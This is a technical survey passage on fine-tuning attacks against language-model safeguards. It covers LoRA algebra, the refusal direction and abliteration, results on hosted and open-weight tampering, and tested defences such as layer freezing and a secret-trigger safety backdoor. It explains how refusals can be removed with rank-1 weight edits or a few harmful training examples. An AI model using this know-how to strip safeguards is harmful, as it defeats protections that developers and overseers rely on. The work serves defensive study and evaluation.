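# Fine-tuning attacks on the safety-relevant internals of language models, and what limits the attacker

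## Safeguards in the weights and the attacker who can retrain them

A fine-tuning attack is further training of a language model to weaken or remove its safeguards. To build these safeguards, a developer may have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, trained it further to remove specific knowledge, or left certain texts out of its training data from the start. In each case the result is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone who can continue the training can change them again. The open questions are how large a change to the weights, how many examples and how much computing an attack needs, and how a tester can tell whether an attack failed because the safeguard was strong or because the attack was badly run.

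### How training changes a model

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such a network as layers of simple processing nodes, with a weight setting the strength of each connection between nodes. The weights of each layer are stored as matrices, and even a model that runs on a laptop can have billions of weights. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its matrices, applies a few further operations and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The weights are the same for every text but the activations differ, so a trained safeguard is stored in the weights and takes effect through the activations.

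Training needs a measure of error, the loss. In ordinary language-model training the loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of the training text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. The gradient consists of one number per weight: the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Moving each weight a little way in the opposite direction lowers the loss. One such move is a step, and in its plainest form, gradient descent, it reads

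new weights = old weights − η × gradient

where η is the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes. A rate that is too low leaves the weights almost where they were, and one that is too high can wreck the model.

Computing the gradient over a whole dataset at every step would be slow, so training code estimates it from a small group of examples, called a batch. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate but takes more computation per step. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset. With 1,000 examples and a batch size of 10, an epoch takes 100 steps. Doubling the batch size halves the number of steps unless the trainer adds epochs to compensate. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into steps. Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam, a common choice for language models, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so weights with small gradients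 move about as far as weights with large ones.

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and gives the model most of its knowledge. Post-training is far smaller, and includes supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that human raters prefer. A fine-tuning attack is technically another round of post-training, with a dataset and purpose that the developer did not choose.

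### Three safeguards and what they rest on

During post-training, developers fine-tune the model on demonstrations and ratings until it declines harmful requests. Many add adversarial training, in which they construct prompts that get past the refusals and train on those too. None of this removes knowledge from the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several results which suggest that the change it makes is shallow. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends on a single direction in the model's activations, meaning one fixed pattern across the numbers that pass between layers. Erasing the pattern stopped the model from refusing, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning often leaves the model's capabilities intact and puts a small local "wrapper" around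 them. These results suggest that an attacker can remove the refusals with a small change to the model, without teaching it anything new.

Unlearning tries to remove the capability itself. The developer trains the finished model with an algorithm meant to suppress, for example, its knowledge of biological hazards, and the safeguard depends on the activations no longer carrying usable information about the subject. RepNoise, by Rosati and colleagues, pushes the activations that harmful text produces towards random noise, while a second part of the training objective preserves performance on harmless tasks. Its protection depended on changes to the lower layers. Freezing them during the defensive training removed almost all of the effect, whereas freezing the upper layers removed almost none. Li and colleagues report, however, that small shifts in the type of harmful data can leave the defence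 nearly useless, and that small changes in learning rate can make it collapse. Bengio and colleagues likewise describe current unlearning algorithms as potentially fragile, with unintended effects on other abilities. It is always uncertain whether such training has deleted the knowledge or only made it hard to reach.

Filtering pre-training data avoids that doubt, at least in principle. The developer removes texts on a dangerous subject before training, so no weights encode the knowledge and an attacker has to supply it. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this can prevent adversarial fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also reduce some beneficial abilities.

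*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effects of filtering seem to last when it covers a whole domain of science or engineering, but they do not last for simple propensities, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, or for some niche scientific topics. One filtering effort on gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable model family, proved ineffective, and a filter that used less than 1% of the model's training compute discarded many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. The difference between domains and propensities makes sense if a few examples are enough to teach a model a manner of answering but not a subject like virology.

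### Downloaded weights and hosted fine-tuning

How much of this an attacker can change depends on where the weights are. Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model. Attackers who do so choose the data, the layers to train, the learning rate, the number of steps and the number of attempts. They can also skip training and edit the weights directly, or interfere with the activations while the model runs. As Casper and colleagues point out, a user who runs the model can switch off the filters that screen requests and answers from outside it. Developers cannot recall the weights once they have been downloaded. Microsoft and NVIDIA conclude in a joint paper for companies that run such models that safeguards that a provider runs "are no longer universally enforceable", according to the summary in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*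 (2026).

The alternative is a fine-tuning service, where the provider keeps the weights on its own servers. The customer uploads examples and can use the resulting model only through the provider's interface. The provider can set the size of the update, cap the examples and steps, screen the data, test the result before handing it over and withdraw it later. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that whole classes of defence depend on this control, because they intervene during the customer's fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards. In BackdoorAlign, for example, which Li and colleagues describe, the provider adds as few as 11 safety examples to the customer's dataset, each starting with a secret string of 150 random tokens. The provider then restores the safe behaviour by putting the same string in front of every request to the finished model. This does not work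 against an attacker who holds the weights, because the attacker decides what goes in front of a request.

Hossain and colleagues describe datasets that hosted attackers craft to pass the provider's moderation and still shift the model's behaviour, for instance by mixing a small share of harmful examples into ordinary ones. Benign fine-tuning can also erode safety training unintentionally. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the risks of open models, but it can also happen on a provider's servers, where the provider can look for it.

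### Altered models in 2026

Press reports from 2026 give some idea of how many people use open access. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May, put the number of "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. In The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times report, the developer of one free tool counted more than 3,500 models altered with it and 13 million downloads of them. The reporters used the tool on a Meta model in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. By the autumn, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported more than 29,000 Hugging Face repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. The first count covers one method, the second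 one tool, and the third any repository with a certain label, so they can't be combined to measure growth.

They are also mostly counts of abliteration, not fine-tuning. Abliteration finds the pattern behind refusal in the weights and cancels it directly, and according to WXXI News, people have altered more models on Hugging Face this way than by other methods. The reports are good evidence that refusal training is easy to remove once the weights are public, but weaker evidence about what further training can or cannot do. The effect of abliteration can be drastic. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, scored Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at 97 out of 100 on its test of refusals, and an abliterated copy at about 3. Hugging Face objected that "abliterated" does not mean "harmful". It said that when its staff were investigating a break-in to its servers, closed models mistook the work for an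 attack and refused, so the staff turned to Chinese open-weight models.

### When an attack counts as a success

That objection raises a measurement problem, because a model that no longer refuses may still be unable to help with anything dangerous, and a refusal score alone doesn't show whether it can. Hossain and colleagues use StrongREJECT, a harmfulness score that measures more than refusal. A grading model reads each answer to a harmful request and marks it from 0 to 1 on whether it complies, how specific it is and how convincing it sounds. The grading model does not check whether the answer is true. An attack that trains too hard can therefore leave a model that agrees to everything and still gets a high mark, even though it has lost much of its competence.

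Hossain and colleagues therefore impose a utility constraint. An attack counts only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, falls by no more than 10% relative to the original, so a model that scored 50% must still score at least 45%. Without this constraint, they obtained models that scored as harmful but had lost the abilities that would make them dangerous. They ran the test on 560 questions, which gives a sampling error of about two percentage points for a model near 50%, so some attacks will be misclassified by chance. MMLU-Pro is a fair stand-in for general ability. When its score fell by 10% or more, scores on tests of instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79 to 89% of cases.

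With both measures in place, they tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with extra defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 training configurations and kept the most harmful result that met the constraint. Every model's harmfulness score was above 0.74 under its worst attack. A single attempt would usually score lower, but an attacker who holds the weights can make many.

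### What the attacker can express and what the attacker can find

An attack succeeds if it changes the weights in a way that raises the harmfulness score and satisfies the utility constraint. For a weight matrix W, the weight update ΔW is the matrix after fine-tuning minus the matrix before it. An attacker can produce a suitable update only if the attack method allows one and training can reach it with the examples, steps, computing power and trial runs available.

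Let E be the set of updates that the fine-tuning method can express, and F the subset of E that training can find within the budget. If E contains no successful update, more data or training time will not help. If E contains a successful update but F does not, the attack still fails.

Full fine-tuning trains every weight, so it places no restriction on E. The weights of an otherwise identical model without the safeguard are always among the possible results. This is one way to see why Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, and that defences can at best make this onerous. A defender can gain against this attacker only by limiting F. A low-rank adapter, which builds the update from a pair of thin matrices, also shrinks E, and a provider that fixes the adapter's size, the data and the number of training steps limits both sets.

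How much each limit matters depends on the safeguard. Changing a model's disposition can take little training data. In a harmless case from November 2026, Nous Research, an American laboratory, retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to stop it repeating Chinese state messaging. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors* reports that the share of propaganda-like answers fell from 22% to 1% on the laboratory's own evaluation, after training on about 52.8 million tokens. A pre-training set of a trillion tokens would be roughly 19,000 times larger. The laboratory concluded that the values in any open model are "only ever one fine-tune away". This may well be right for values, but it does not apply to knowledge that filtering kept out of the weights, because the attacker has to find the missing material and then get the model to learn it.

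An attack can fail for different reasons that produce the same low harmfulness score. The adapter may have been too narrow to hold the necessary change, or the learning rate may have been too low to reach it in the steps allowed. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to hold the adapter's size fixed, tune the training settings, and keep adding data and steps until the score stops rising.

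## How a low-rank adapter changes a weight matrix

The most common way to fine-tune a large model without training all of its weights is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. For each weight matrix that they want to adapt, they freeze the original W and train two thin matrices beside it. If W has m rows and n columns, the adapted matrix is

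W' = W + (α/r)BA

where B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, r is the rank and α is a constant that scales the result. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the weight update ΔW is (α/r)BA. Hu and colleagues started from the hypothesis that adapting a model to a task needs a change of low rank. On GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough. As *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) notes, dividing by r makes the size of the update depend mainly on α, which also affects the choice of learning rate.

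Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero, W' equals W, and the adapted model gives the same outputs as the original. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole of W, the gradient for B is (α/r)GAᵀ and the gradient for A is (α/r)BᵀG, where ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. If A and B both started at zero, both gradients would be zero and the adapter would never learn. With a random A, the first step changes only B. A starts to change at the second step, but Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains that changes to A have almost no effect on the model while B is small.

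*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compares the first step of adapter training with that of full fine-tuning under plain gradient descent. Full fine-tuning changes W by −ηG, while the adapter changes it by −η(α/r)²GAᵀA, which keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the r input directions in the random A, and rescales it. The two methods therefore produce different weights from the first step, even on identical examples.

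### What A and B each control

When a layer receives an input x, the adapter adds (α/r)B(Ax) to its output. Ax consists of r numbers, each the dot product of x with one row of A. Multiplying by B sums the columns of B, weighted by those numbers. The adapter therefore responds only to the part of x that lies in the span of A's rows, and it changes the output only within the span of B's columns. If x is orthogonal to every row of A, the adapter doesn't change the output.

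A rank-1 update to a 3 by 3 matrix, with α = 1, shows this:

```
W  =  2  0  1      B =  1      A =  0  1  1
      0  1  0           0
      1  0  3           2

BA =  0  1  1      W' = 2  1  2
      0  0  0           0  1  0
      0  2  2           1  2  5
```

For the input (0, 1, 0), Ax is 1, so the adapter adds one copy of B to the output, changing it from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 2). For (0, 2, 1), Ax is 3, so it adds three copies, changing the output from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 2, 9). For (0, 1, −1), Ax is 0, so the original and adapted matrices both give (−1, 1, −3). The adapter never changes the second output number, because B has a zero there. A rank-16 update is the sum of 16 such pieces, each with its own row of A and column of B.

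Training B matters more than training A. In *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older text model, several times. Runs on the same task ended with similar B matrices even from different random starts, while runs on different tasks from the same start ended with similar A matrices, so A depended mostly on its starting values. Freezing a random A and training only B worked nearly as well as training both, but freezing B and training only A worked much worse. The researchers argue this is because a layer's inputs are redundant, so r random directions still carry much of the information, whereas a random B confines the changes to r arbitrary output directions.

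### How many numbers the attacker trains

Full fine-tuning of an m by n matrix trains mn numbers, while a rank-r adapter trains r(m + n). For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in models of about eight billion weights, full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 numbers, a rank-16 adapter trains 131,072 and a rank-1 adapter trains 8,192. At rank 2,048, the adapter has as many numbers as the matrix.

The rank applies to each matrix separately, so even a rank-1 adapter has many trainable parameters across a whole model. Thinking Machines counts about 3 million for Llama 3.1 8B.

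The saving in arithmetic is smaller, because the model still has to multiply by W. For an N by N matrix, full fine-tuning needs N² multiplications to compute the output, another N² to pass the gradient back to earlier layers and a third N² to compute the gradient for W. An adapter replaces the third N² with about 6Nr multiplications. At N = 4096 and r = 16, this brings the total to 67% of that for full fine-tuning. Memory use falls further, because the optimiser stores no data for frozen weights. Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

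### Removing one direction takes rank 1

Let u be a direction in a matrix's output, written as a column of m numbers with length 1. The output Wx contains the amount uᵀWx of that direction. Subtracting it gives

Wx − u(uᵀWx) = (W − uuᵀW)x

so the edited matrix is W' = W + (−u)(uᵀW). The first factor is a single column and the second is a single row. This is the LoRA formula with r = 1, α = 1, B = −u and A = uᵀW. The direction is gone for every possible input, because uᵀW' = uᵀW − (uᵀu)uᵀW, and uᵀu = 1.

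With the W above and u = (0.6, 0, 0.8), A is (2, 0, 3), and the edited matrix has rows (0.8, 0, −0.8), (0, 1, 0) and (−0.6, 0, 0.6). Adding 0.6 times the first row to 0.8 times the third gives zero in every column. Removing k perpendicular directions takes an update of rank at most k.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) applies this identity to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, the running total of activations to which each layer adds its output. The paper shows that this edit has the same effect as deleting the direction from the activations while the model runs.

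If a behaviour depends on one direction, as the evidence suggests for refusal in many models, limiting an adapter's rank does little to prevent an attacker from removing that behaviour. A provider that cuts the permitted rank from 16 to 1 greatly reduces the set of updates a customer can express, but a rank-1 update can still cancel the direction in a given matrix. Training may not find that update within the budget.

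Which matrices an adapter changes can matter more than its rank. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared adapters with full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning and found that the adapters left the embedding layer, which turns tokens into activations, unchanged. The embedding layer also writes to the residual stream, so a standard adapter cannot reproduce the whole edit exactly. The protection this gives depends on how much of the direction comes from the embeddings.

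### Merging and the choice of matrices

After training, Hu and colleagues add the update to W and store only the sum. The merged model is as large and as fast as the original, and subtracting (α/r)BA recovers W. An attacker who holds the weights can therefore publish a merged model that runs without a separate adapter. Anyone with the original weights can still tell how the attacker made it, because subtracting them from the merged weights leaves a difference of rank at most r, apart from rounding errors. A fine-tuning service has a reason to keep adapters separate, because one server can hold many customers' adapters alongside a single copy of the model.

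The attacker, or the provider, also chooses which matrices to adapt. Transformers, the standard design for language models, combine attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, for simplicity and to keep the adapter small. Thinking Machines found that on Llama 3.1 8B, an attention-only adapter of rank 256 learned less well than a feed-forward-only adapter of rank 128, although each had about a quarter of a billion trainable numbers. Adapting both kinds of matrix worked no better than adapting the feed-forward ones alone. The same ordering held in a smaller supervised experiment and in reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines did not test attacks, but its results suggest that a tester who adapts only the attention matrices may underestimate the attacker.

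### How evenly an update spreads over its directions

The rank r is only a ceiling, and an adapter of rank 256 may do nearly all its work in two or three directions. To see this, researchers use the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into rank-1 pieces. Each piece has an input direction, an output direction and a strength σ, called its singular value, and the strongest piece comes first. The stable rank is

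(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

An update with four equally strong pieces has stable rank 4. If the strengths are 10, 1, 1 and 1, the rank is still 4 but the stable rank is 1.03.

In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping trained adapters on two sizes of RoBERTa at ranks from 1 up to the full width of the layer, choosing the best learning rate each time. The stable rank of the updates grew much more slowly than the adapter's rank and stayed within a narrow range. *PoLAR* (2025) also reports low stable rank but treats it as a defect. Its alternative way of building the adapter kept the stable rank higher and improved accuracy on models of 350 million to 27 billion weights, often by more at higher ranks. Awofeso and colleagues think low stable rank helps, since accuracy fell in their runs once the stable rank of the adapted weights passed a certain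 point. They tested only three classification tasks on small models, so *PoLAR*'s case that LoRA wastes some of its rank is stronger for large language models.

The gradient itself seems to be one limit on how many strong directions a LoRA update has. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) proves, for gradient descent under certain conditions, that the stable rank of each step's update is at most a constant times the stable rank of the full gradient. If the gradient has few strong directions, raising the adapter's rank r need not add many more to the update. The constant includes a factor of 64, so the theorem describes how the update's stable rank scales but does not predict it closely. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) measured the effective rank of LoRA gradients, a related quantity based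 on the entropy of the singular values, and found it close to 1 regardless of r.

Training settings also affect the effective rank of the update. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained a rank-768 adapter on RoBERTa, the update had an effective rank above 100 with α = 2r and below 50 with α fixed at 8. Full fine-tuning on the same task gave an effective rank above 400. A failed attack at rank 256 is therefore poor evidence that 256 directions were not enough, because the adapter may have used only a few of them.

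Full fine-tuning sometimes concentrates its change in fewer directions. In *Behemoth* (2026), an experiment with synthetic data, a single fact was changed by full fine-tuning, and 95% of the update to each matrix lay in fewer than 40 of 256 directions. That number was a poor predictor of the adapter rank needed for the same edit.

All these measures use only the weights, but the rank a task needs depends on the model's inputs as well as on the singular values. Conangla Planes (2026) points out in *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* that a direction in an update with a large singular value has no effect if the inputs never activate it, while one with a smaller singular value may matter on nearly every input.

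Stable rank also applies to activations. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, subtracted a one-billion-weight model's average activation for harmless prompts from its activations for harmful ones, and found that the differences had a stable rank of about 1 to 3. Training on refusals with more varied opening words raised the stable rank and made removing a single direction less effective. Labunets did not test removing several directions. By the algebra above, each extra direction takes one more unit of rank, so a rank-16 adapter would still have enough rank to remove a refusal spread over three or four.

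### New directions in the adapted matrix

Early comparisons presented LoRA as a milder form of full fine-tuning. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues trained models on programming and mathematics and found that adapters of the usual low ranks learned less than full fine-tuning but kept more of the model's other abilities. *What Broke & Why* found that LoRA moved the weights about one-seventh as far as full fine-tuning did.

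Shuttleworth and colleagues found that full fine-tuning and LoRA also make different kinds of change. They compared the output directions of matrices before and after fine-tuning in RoBERTa and two 7-billion-weight LLaMA models. After full fine-tuning, the ten strongest directions nearly always matched directions in the original matrix. After LoRA, some of the strongest directions resembled none of the original ones. They call a direction an intruder dimension when its cosine similarity to every original direction is below a threshold such as 0.5. Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A new direction can be far from every original direction even though the original directions together span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, a direction equally similar to all of them has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 to each.

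Intruder dimensions appeared in a LLaMA model at ranks up to 256 and vanished at rank 2,048. To test their effect, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix after training. In one LLaMA model trained on mathematics, cutting these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the damage to the model's predictions on general text and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. In RoBERTa, weakening a neighbouring original direction instead made the damage worse. These results are good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting (loss of earlier abilities) during fine-tuning. LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning in most runs, but it forgot more at high learning rates and when one model was trained on six tasks in a row.

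*The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives a formula for predicting when intruders appear. It uses only the original matrix's singular values to compute a critical strength, and an intruder should appear when the strongest piece of the update exceeds it. In tests on 18 adapters across seven models, the prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold on 82% of layers, but using each adapter's median threshold for all its layers did equally well. Intruders appeared at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted. The formula is more useful for identifying which layers are at risk before training.

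The formula also explains why LoRA differs from full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning spread its update over roughly 385 directions on Qwen2.5-7B and 345 on Llama 3.1 8B, and its strongest component was 100 to 200 times smaller than the threshold. LoRA makes a comparable change in at most r directions, so its strongest component is far larger.

Models differ widely in how readily they develop intruders. With rank-256 adapters and the same training recipe, intruders appeared in none of OLMo-2 7B's layers and 91% of Mistral 7B's. Halving the learning rate cut Mistral's share to 27%. Xie and Alanwar used one recipe for all their own adapters and trained five of the seven models on mathematics alone, so other tasks may give a different ranking. Neither they nor Shuttleworth and colleagues measured refusals or harmful answers. Under the utility constraint, a tester who uses one strong setting on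 both models may have to discard more attacks on Mistral because they damaged the model, even if its safeguards are just as easy to remove.

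## What fine-tuning changes inside a model that refuses

An adapter with enough rank to remove a safeguard still has to change a part of the model that matters for refusal. Refusal seems to depend on a few directions, so several research groups have built defences that protect those directions. These defences work against some fine-tuning but tend to fail when the attacker uses more harmful data or knows what the defender has protected.

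### Reading refusal from activations

The simplest search starts with two sets of prompts, one harmful and one harmless. The researcher runs both through the model, records the activations at a layer and subtracts one average from the other:

d = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

The vector d, scaled to length 1, is a candidate for the refusal direction. It may instead reflect differences in topic or vocabulary between the two sets of prompts. The correlation shows that the activations carry information about the type of prompt, but the model may not use that information when it refuses.

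*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used linear probes to test how well models' activations separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. A linear probe is a simple classifier that scores each prompt by a weighted sum of the activations it produces. The paper reports each probe's AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing. Probes reached 0.946 to 0.976 in three models with refusal training, and 0.907 to 0.944 in the base versions, which had been through pre-training only. Most of the ability to tell the prompts apart therefore comes from pre-training, not from safety training.

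Ablation, which means deleting something and watching what changes, gives stronger evidence. Lee and colleagues repeated the test that Arditi and colleagues introduced, deleting the refusal direction from the activations at every layer. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 92–99% to 2–6%, while deleting a random direction changed nothing. This shows that the intact model needs the direction to refuse, but not that the direction is enough to produce a refusal or that a fine-tuning attack works by erasing it.

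To test that, they fine-tuned the models on harmful data and then added the refusal direction back into the activations. The best result on Llama-3.1-8B was 37% refusal, against 92% before the attack. On Qwen2.5-14B, one setting reached 98% refusal, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, none of which it had refused originally.

They also replaced a layer's whole activation in the attacked model with the original model's, and compared this with restoring only the strongest direction of the difference between the two. Restoring the single direction recovered at most 39% as many refusals as restoring the whole activation on Llama-3.1-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, but at least 89% as many on OLMo-2-13B. The damage from fine-tuning is therefore close to one-dimensional in some models but not in others, even where deleting one direction is enough to stop refusals.

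Probes also help show what an attack leaves intact. In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the original Llama-2-7B-Chat and applied them to fine-tuned copies. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points at every layer, and they concluded that fine-tuning had changed the features that trigger safe answers. Lee and colleagues found something similar after attacks with 100 harmful examples. With its old cut-off, the probe was right at most 60% of the time in 49 of 72 measurements, but its AUROC stayed between 0.750 and 0.995. Scores for harmful and harmless prompts had shifted together, so harmful prompts still tended to score higher. A detector that reads activations may therefore keep a usable signal after an attack, but its original settings may no longer work.

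### Reading refusal from the weights

Another approach compares the model's weights before and after safety training. For each matrix, the change is

ΔW_safe = W_aligned − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the right-hand side is the singular value decomposition, with output directions u and input directions v. If U_k is the matrix whose columns are u₁ to u_k, the safety subspace is the span of those columns, and

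Proj_k(M) = U_k U_kᵀ M

is the part of any matrix M that lies in it. The value of k has to be small for this to mean much. The difference between two trained square matrices usually has full rank, and if k included every direction, the projection would return M unchanged.

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, measured how small k can be. They safety-trained Llama-2-7B and Mistral 7B on between 22,500 and 65,600 examples of human preferences, then went back to the base weights and added only the k strongest directions of the change that training had made to each matrix. They looked for the smallest k that brought the attack success rate within one percentage point of the fully trained model's. The attack success rate was the share of 100 harmful requests that the model answered in a way a grading model marked as maximally harmful. Six directions per matrix were enough for the Llama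 model trained on the most data, and three were enough for the others.

In the six-direction Llama model, the ten strongest directions accounted for only 39% of the size of the weight change, measured by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). So safety training changed the weights in many directions, but a few were enough to make the model refuse these requests.

Perin and colleagues argue that later fine-tuning weakens safety by counteracting those few directions. In the same Llama model, the ten directions accounted for 39% of the total change from the base weights. After they fine-tuned the model on school mathematics problems, that share fell to 22% and the attack success rate rose from 0% to 15%. Across four versions of the model, those that kept more of the share also tended to stay safer.

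This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the share can fall without any damage to the safety directions. Suppose the safety part of a matrix's change has size 3 and the rest, perpendicular to it, has size 4. The total is 5, so the safety share is 60%. If fine-tuning adds a change of size 12 perpendicular to both, the total becomes 13 and the share falls to 23%, although the safety part still has size 3.

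### Does safety have directions of its own?

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, studied how much refusal training overlaps with what a model already does. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion weights to refuse, using either an adapter or full fine-tuning, and compared the main input directions of each weight update with those of the original matrix. The largest similarity was typically below 0.1 for adapters and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

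Full fine-tuning also had larger side effects than training an adapter. Training an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on safety data alone cut the success rate of one set of jailbreak prompts from 18.3% to 0.45% and lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 54.5 to 53.5. Full fine-tuning on the same data cut the success rate to 0.05%, but the MMLU score fell to 9.3.

The similarity test is limited because Mou and colleagues compared only eight directions from each matrix, out of thousands. A low similarity therefore doesn't mean that the update avoids everything the model uses. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction would also be nearly perpendicular to any eight others. The results on general ability are better evidence that refusals can be added with little loss of that ability.

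If an adapter can install refusals with little effect on general ability, then subtracting it removes them with similarly little effect, and the subtraction has the same low rank. An attacker still has to find that update or one like it, and Mou and colleagues did not test harmful fine-tuning. But their result gives a defender no reason to expect that removing refusals must damage the model's other abilities.

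*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) questions whether safety has a separate subspace that linear methods can isolate, in either weights or activations. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, cite this work as a limitation of their own repair. They describe the subspace they take from W_aligned − W_base as a proxy that may be noisy, incomplete or mixed with other things the model learned. This is a particular problem for commercial models, because the difference between the base and chat models includes everything learned after pre-training, such as following instructions and conversing.

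### Restoring and freezing layers

Lee and colleagues tested whether knowing where refusal comes from helps protect it. They used six models from four families: Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B (built on Llama), OLMo-2-7B and 13B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. They attacked each with rank-16 adapters trained on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples, with three random seeds per combination. They counted an answer as a refusal if it was fluent and contained an explicit refusal phrase. Separately, Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, judged whether the answer was unsafe.

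To find the layers involved, researchers ran the original and the attacked model on identical text. At one layer, they replaced the attacked model's activations with the original's, for the prompt and for every token of the answer. If the attacked model refuses again, its later layers can still turn the original activations into a refusal, so the damage that stopped it from refusing came earlier.

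Refusal returned abruptly as the restored layer got deeper. In Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, restoring layer 12 gave 0–5% refusal, and restoring layer 15 gave 77–91%. Lee and colleagues define the transition depth as the first measured layer at which refusal reaches half of the maximum that restoration can achieve. This depth ranged from 47% to 81% of the way up the network across models. Copying in activations from a harmless prompt produced at most 10% refusal, so the effect depended on the content of the activations.

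Freezing every layer up to the transition depth did not protect refusal when Lee and colleagues repeated the attack and trained only the layers above. With 100 harmful examples, refusal ended at 0–3% on all six models. On Llama, where the freeze covered 18 of 32 layers, refusal fell from 92–96% to 0–1%. Full fine-tuning with the same layers frozen gave the same result.

The freeze did help at smaller doses. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused after the attack, as a range over seeds. The control froze the same number of layers at the opposite end of the network.

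| Model | Harmful examples | No freeze | Freeze up to transition depth | Control freeze | Freeze up to transition depth, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5 | 91–96 | 16–24 | 0–1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18 | 95–98 | 30–50 | 0–2 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5 | 21–52 | 1–5 | 0–3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2 | 33–60 | 26–35 | 0 |

On Llama, the freeze still protected refusal at 10 fine-tuning examples, but the protection had collapsed by 25. On Yi, the control freeze protected refusal almost as well as the real one, so the location of the frozen layers may not have mattered. On OLMo-2-13B, the attack failed at 5 and 10 examples even without a freeze, so those runs could not show whether freezing helped.

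The share of harmful data in a mixed dataset had a similar effect. When 5 of 100 training examples were harmful, the freeze kept Llama's refusal rate at 74–92%, compared with 0–10% without it, and the model still learned the harmless task. With the freeze in place, the refusal rate fell to 8–14% at 15 harmful examples and 0–4% at 35. A provider could use such a freeze to protect customers whose data accidentally contains a little harmful material, but it would not stop a customer who deliberately includes more.

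Freezing also made the answers less harmful than the refusal rates suggest. On all six models, Llama Guard rated the restricted attack less harmful than the unrestricted one. On OLMo-2-13B, the share of answers it classified as unsafe fell from 89–95% to 23–63%. Across the six models, the share of answers with no refusal phrase that it still classified as safe rose from 7% to 30%. Two-thirds of these contained a legal or ethical warning, and some restated the request and then called it illegal.

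### Where the damage went

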